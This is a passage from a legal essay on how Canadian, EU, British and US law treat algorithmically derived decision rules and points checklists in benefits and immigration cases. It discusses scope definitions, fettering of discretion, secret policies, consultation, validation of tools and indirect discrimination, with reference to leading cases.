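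Canada's Directive covers much more than artificial intelligence, and it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. Before its amendment in June 2025, it defined an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and listed rules-based systems and regression among the techniques. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes an example of a covered system that uses "machine-defined criteria" to sort applications by complexity, which closely matches visa triage.

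The Guide leaves out software that applies straightforward criteria from a law, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying them takes no judgement. A rule that an algorithm found in past decisions is different because it replaces the judgement that officers used to exercise.

Whether the Directive covers a printed page of rules is less clear. It covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" used to assess a client. A points checklist made by rounding a regression is arguably a statistical model, even when an official adds up the points in her head. But under the Guide, the Directive applies only where a decision is fully or partly automated, and nothing is automated when an official works from paper. The Guide also excludes research, tests on sample data, and drafting documents. A department could therefore argue that deriving the rules was research and applying them was ordinary office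 work, so neither step was covered.

That reading would suit the department but is hard to reconcile with the Directive's purpose. Departments within its scope have to publish an impact assessment before they start using a system, and test the data and the model for unintended bias. If the system has more than a minor impact, they must also have experts review it and publish at least a summary of the findings. A biased rule does the same harm whether officials or software apply it. The Guide invites departments to comply voluntarily when a system falls outside the scope.

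### The AI Act and rules learned before use

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system can meet some parts of this definition while developers are building it and others once it is in use. Inference includes deriving a model from data during the building phase, and the system doesn't have to keep learning after that. An agency therefore can't avoid the Act just by stopping the learning before the first new case.

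The manual step is a better reason to think the page is outside the Act. A system must have some autonomy to fall under the Act, and the Guidelines exclude systems designed to work solely with "full manual human involvement and intervention". When the official does the arithmetic herself, no machine produces anything about Rosa. But the program that derived the rules did infer something from data, and a claimant could argue that the agency used it to help decide who gets benefits, with the page as its output. The Guidelines don't discuss a case like this.

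If software applies the rules, the agency might claim another exclusion, which covers systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Because of the word "solely", that claim should fail if an algorithm drafted the rules and staff only approved them. Canada's visa rules, for example, would not count as defined solely by people.

The Guidelines also exclude some uses of traditional methods such as logistic regression. A checklist made by select, regress and round might therefore fall outside the Act while a similar page from CORELS falls inside it, even though officials couldn't tell the two apart. The status of simple calculators is also uncertain. According to the Guidelines, a system that turns manually entered facts into a recommendation has some independence, but Privacy World's *Understanding the scope of artificial intelligence (AI) system definition* (2025) lists spreadsheets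 that carry out fixed calculations as excluded. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), commenting on the draft, says the examples have no obvious underlying logic. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Agencies now have longer to prepare for the main duties on high-risk uses, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and examining visa applications. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

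### What "rules-based" means for a British enforcement tool

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) for people who may face detention or deportation. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* describes a complaint to the ICO by the campaign group Privacy International, which says IPIC uses "business rules" to rank casework and recommend whether to detain or remove people or deny them services.

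The phrase "business rules" suggests that the tool follows fixed instructions rather than producing a fresh prediction from a complex model. This would make it easier to inspect, provided that someone outside the department could see the rules. But the phrase doesn't show who or what wrote them. If EU law applied and Home Office staff had written all the rules, the tool would probably fall outside the EU's definition of AI. It could fall within that definition if an algorithm had found the same rules in old case files.

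Whether people or a machine wrote the rules settles little under British data protection law. Rules written entirely by people can still produce a solely automated decision if software applies them and nobody is meaningfully involved. In a complaint that the ICO is investigating, Privacy International alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations from the Home Office's IPIC tool with little scrutiny. If the allegation is right, the recommendations may in practice be decisions, however simple the rules are.

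### Whether officials may be bound by the rules

When a statute tells an official to decide something, courts expect her to use her own judgment. An official who treats a policy as the answer to every case *fetters her discretion*, and a court can set her decision aside. This principle is well established in Canada and Britain. It applies to policies written by committees, so it should also apply to policies drafted by an algorithm.

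The Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule against treating guidelines as binding in *Kanthasamy v. Canada* (2015). Jeyakannan Kanthasamy, a young Tamil man from Sri Lanka whose refugee claim had failed, asked to apply for permanent residence from within Canada on humanitarian and compassionate grounds. The department's guidelines described such cases as ones of "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate hardship". The officer treated this phrase as a test he had to pass and refused him. The majority of the court held that officers could consult the guidelines but could not let them limit which facts they considered, and it set the refusal aside.

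Rosa's official could make the same mistake. If she writes "three points, so I have to hold the payment" and ignores the employer's letter, she is treating the score as binding instead of using her own judgment. A court is much less likely to intervene if she reads the letter and explains why it doesn't reassure her. McEvenue and Mann explain that decisions must be reasonable and have a clear enough justification, but don't have to be perfect.

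Some rules would be unlawful even if officials were willing to depart from them. Suppose the housing statute entitles everyone below a certain income to the allowance. The agency can use points to decide whose income to check. It can't refuse an eligible tenant because she has five points, since that would add a condition that the legislature didn't enact. But if the legislature wrote the points into the statute, officials would have to follow them, and Rosa couldn't rely on the principle against fettering.

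In *De Moura Gomes v. Rubio*, an American court recently rejected a strict visa policy that did not involve machine learning. In January 2026 the US State Department had told its consular officers to refuse immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries while it reconsidered how to judge whether applicants might come to depend on government benefits. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the plaintiff was a Brazilian entrepreneur who had invested $500,000 in an Arizona hotel project in 2018 and had a visa interview scheduled when the freeze began.

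On 31 July 2026 a federal district court ruled the policy unlawful. Congress had left the judgement about future dependence to the consular officer, who had to consider at least the applicant's age, health, family status, finances, education and skills. The policy made all of these factors irrelevant for anyone from a listed country. The court ordered the department to decide the application again by a deadline, but did not require it to grant the visa. It also limited the relief to the plaintiff and his family, so the policy remained in place for other applicants.

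The reasoning would limit how an agency could use a short learned rule-set in the same field. If an algorithm found that age and savings predicted dependence almost as well as the full list of factors, the agency might want a one-page rule that used only those two. Officers could start from that page, but the statute would still require them to consider the other factors. The agency could not defend dropping them by showing that accuracy barely fell, because Congress had made them mandatory.

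Cases are harder when an agency tells officials they may depart from the rules but discourages them from doing so, for example by requiring a manager's review, as with the Home Office's visa streaming tool. A low rate of overrides, like Poland's, doesn't prove that officials fettered their discretion, since they may have agreed with the rules. But it could support a claimant who also had evidence of pressure, such as targets or reprimands for departing from the rules. How much pressure turns a recommendation into an unlawful command is still disputed, and claimants can seldom see the evidence.

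### Publishing the rules and consulting on them

In Britain, an agency can act unlawfully by applying a secret policy. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Lumba*. From 2006 to 2008, the Home Office had an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and faced deportation. Under its published policy, officials should normally have released them. The court held that the Home Office had unlawfully detained the men who brought the case, but awarded them only nominal damages because they would have been detained even under a lawful policy.

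The court held that a person needs to know enough about the policy to make informed representations before the decision, but it did not require agencies to publish every internal detail. Under this test, the housing agency has good reason to publish that varying wages count, because Rosa could then point out her employer's letter, but she may not need to know that the threshold is three.

*Lumba* involved detention and a secret policy that contradicted the published one. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far its reasoning extends to a secret page of rules used only to choose whose documents to check. Rosa's case would look more like *Lumba* if the agency stated on its website that officials assess every claim the same way, while officials used a page of rules to select some people for extra checks.

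Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American federal agencies must also usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it binding. Statements of policy and rules about internal procedure are exempt. Courts look at a rule's practical effect, so an agency can't avoid the duty by calling a binding rule "guidance". In a separate lawsuit about the visa freeze, filed in February 2026, the plaintiffs allege that the State Department changed its standards without this process.

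Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that a change in software can also amount to a rule. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. At one point, the agency removed "release" from the options by changing the system's settings, without formal rulemaking. One study estimated that this halved releases.

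His other example shows how software can restrict officials' reasoning without removing an outcome. Disability examiners at the Social Security Administration must use a program that leads them through a series of screens and writes the official explanation of each decision, which a reviewing court then sees. If the program leaves out a lawful line of reasoning, the court won't see it in the explanation and can't tell whether the examiner considered it.

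Talbert, a data scientist, proposes that agencies consider public consultation when three conditions hold: officials must use the tool, it limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them, and its output enters the record that courts review. This is not current law. He would exempt threshold adjustments that don't materially affect outcomes. An agency couldn't assume that this exemption covered a new threshold on a points checklist, as the two versions of the bail checklist showed.

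The rules on consultation and fettering give American agencies a difficult choice. An agency has a better case for skipping public comment if the page is optional, but officials can then ignore it and decisions may become inconsistent. If the page is compulsory, the agency probably needs to consult, and a court may still find that the page took away a judgement that the statute gave to the official, which consultation can't fix.

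### Secrecy to prevent fraud

Publishing a rule can help people evade it, as Canada's immigration department argues about its visa rules. Canada's Directive has required departments to release source code that the government owns, unless the data is highly classified or access-to-information law would allow them to withhold the code. It also requires them to explain decisions, so a department that can lawfully withhold its code may still have to tell people how it decided their cases.

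British police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the usual safeguards for automated decisions if this is necessary to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime, among other reasons. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, though the affected person may never learn why the software picked her out. A benefits agency could voluntarily adopt a similar arrangement for any line it kept secret.

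Fairness in the individual case may also require some disclosure. McEvenue and Mann write that visa applicants generally know the legal criteria in advance and supply the facts themselves. An officer who relies on something else that the applicant doesn't know about has to give the applicant a chance to respond. McEvenue and Mann think the usual procedure will generally be enough when an AI tool uses only the same criteria and facts. But a learned rule also draws on other people's files. If an officer doubts an applicant because people like her have overstayed, the officer should arguably tell her so and let her answer.

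Applicants can't make that argument if they don't know about the rule. Tao (2025) similarly argues in *Fair Process*, a law thesis on Canadian immigration, that courts struggle to review automated processing because they examine a decision afterwards without a good understanding of how it was made. He recommends writing procedural protections into Canada's immigration statute, so that departments have to get the process right before they refuse anyone.

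### Tools that nobody has validated for the people they assess

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what an agency must do when a tool's accuracy for a particular group is in doubt. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess prisoners, including their risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown the tools were valid for Indigenous people. The service had known about this concern for years but had kept using the tools without checking their validity.

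A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The majority held that this duty covered the scores, and that the service had broken it by failing to investigate whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were inaccurate. His constitutional claims failed, partly because he had no evidence that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

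The difference between those two results matters to the housing agency's foster carers. If a statute requires accurate information, claimants may only need to show that the agency ignored a serious doubt about the rules. Without such a statute, they may have to show that the rules actually treat them worse, which is difficult when the agency has only 40 records. *Ewert* is settled law about Canadian prisons. Whether other agencies have a similar duty depends on their own statutes, although a court could also find it unreasonable to rely on an untested tool.

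### How discrimination law reaches proxies

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can be *indirect discrimination* if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, at a particular disadvantage, even if the rule doesn't mention that characteristic. Such a rule is lawful only if the agency can show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Intention doesn't matter, so the agency can't defend the rule by showing that an algorithm chose a feature used in the rule and nobody meant to harm the group.

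If a proxy matches a protected characteristic closely enough, the law may treat the two as the same. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people over the state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council's rule mentioned only pensions.

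Some laws restrict particular proxies. The SCHUFA judgment quotes a German provision that prohibits companies from scoring people on address data alone when deciding whether to contract with them. If a company uses addresses together with other data, it must tell people beforehand. The ban on using addresses alone is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to look at the list of features, but it would not stop a company from combining the address with one nearly useless feature. The provision also doesn't apply to benefit claims, and the German court that referred the case had serious doubts about whether it was compatible with the GDPR.

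The general law on indirect discrimination is more flexible but requires evidence about groups. Suppose 30 per cent of women who claim the housing allowance have moved in the past year, compared with 15 per cent of men. Women would then be twice as likely to get a point for moving, and a woman whose payment was delayed by that point could ask the agency to justify it. But she would need to know that the point existed, and someone would need figures for women and men, so her legal right is of little practical use if the agency publishes neither.

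The agency would answer that it has a legitimate aim of avoiding overpayments, and that people who move are overpaid more often. That defence would be weaker if the Rashomon set contained an equally accurate page that didn't count moves. An agency that never searched for such a page could not honestly say that none existed, though the law doesn't yet make clear how hard it must look.
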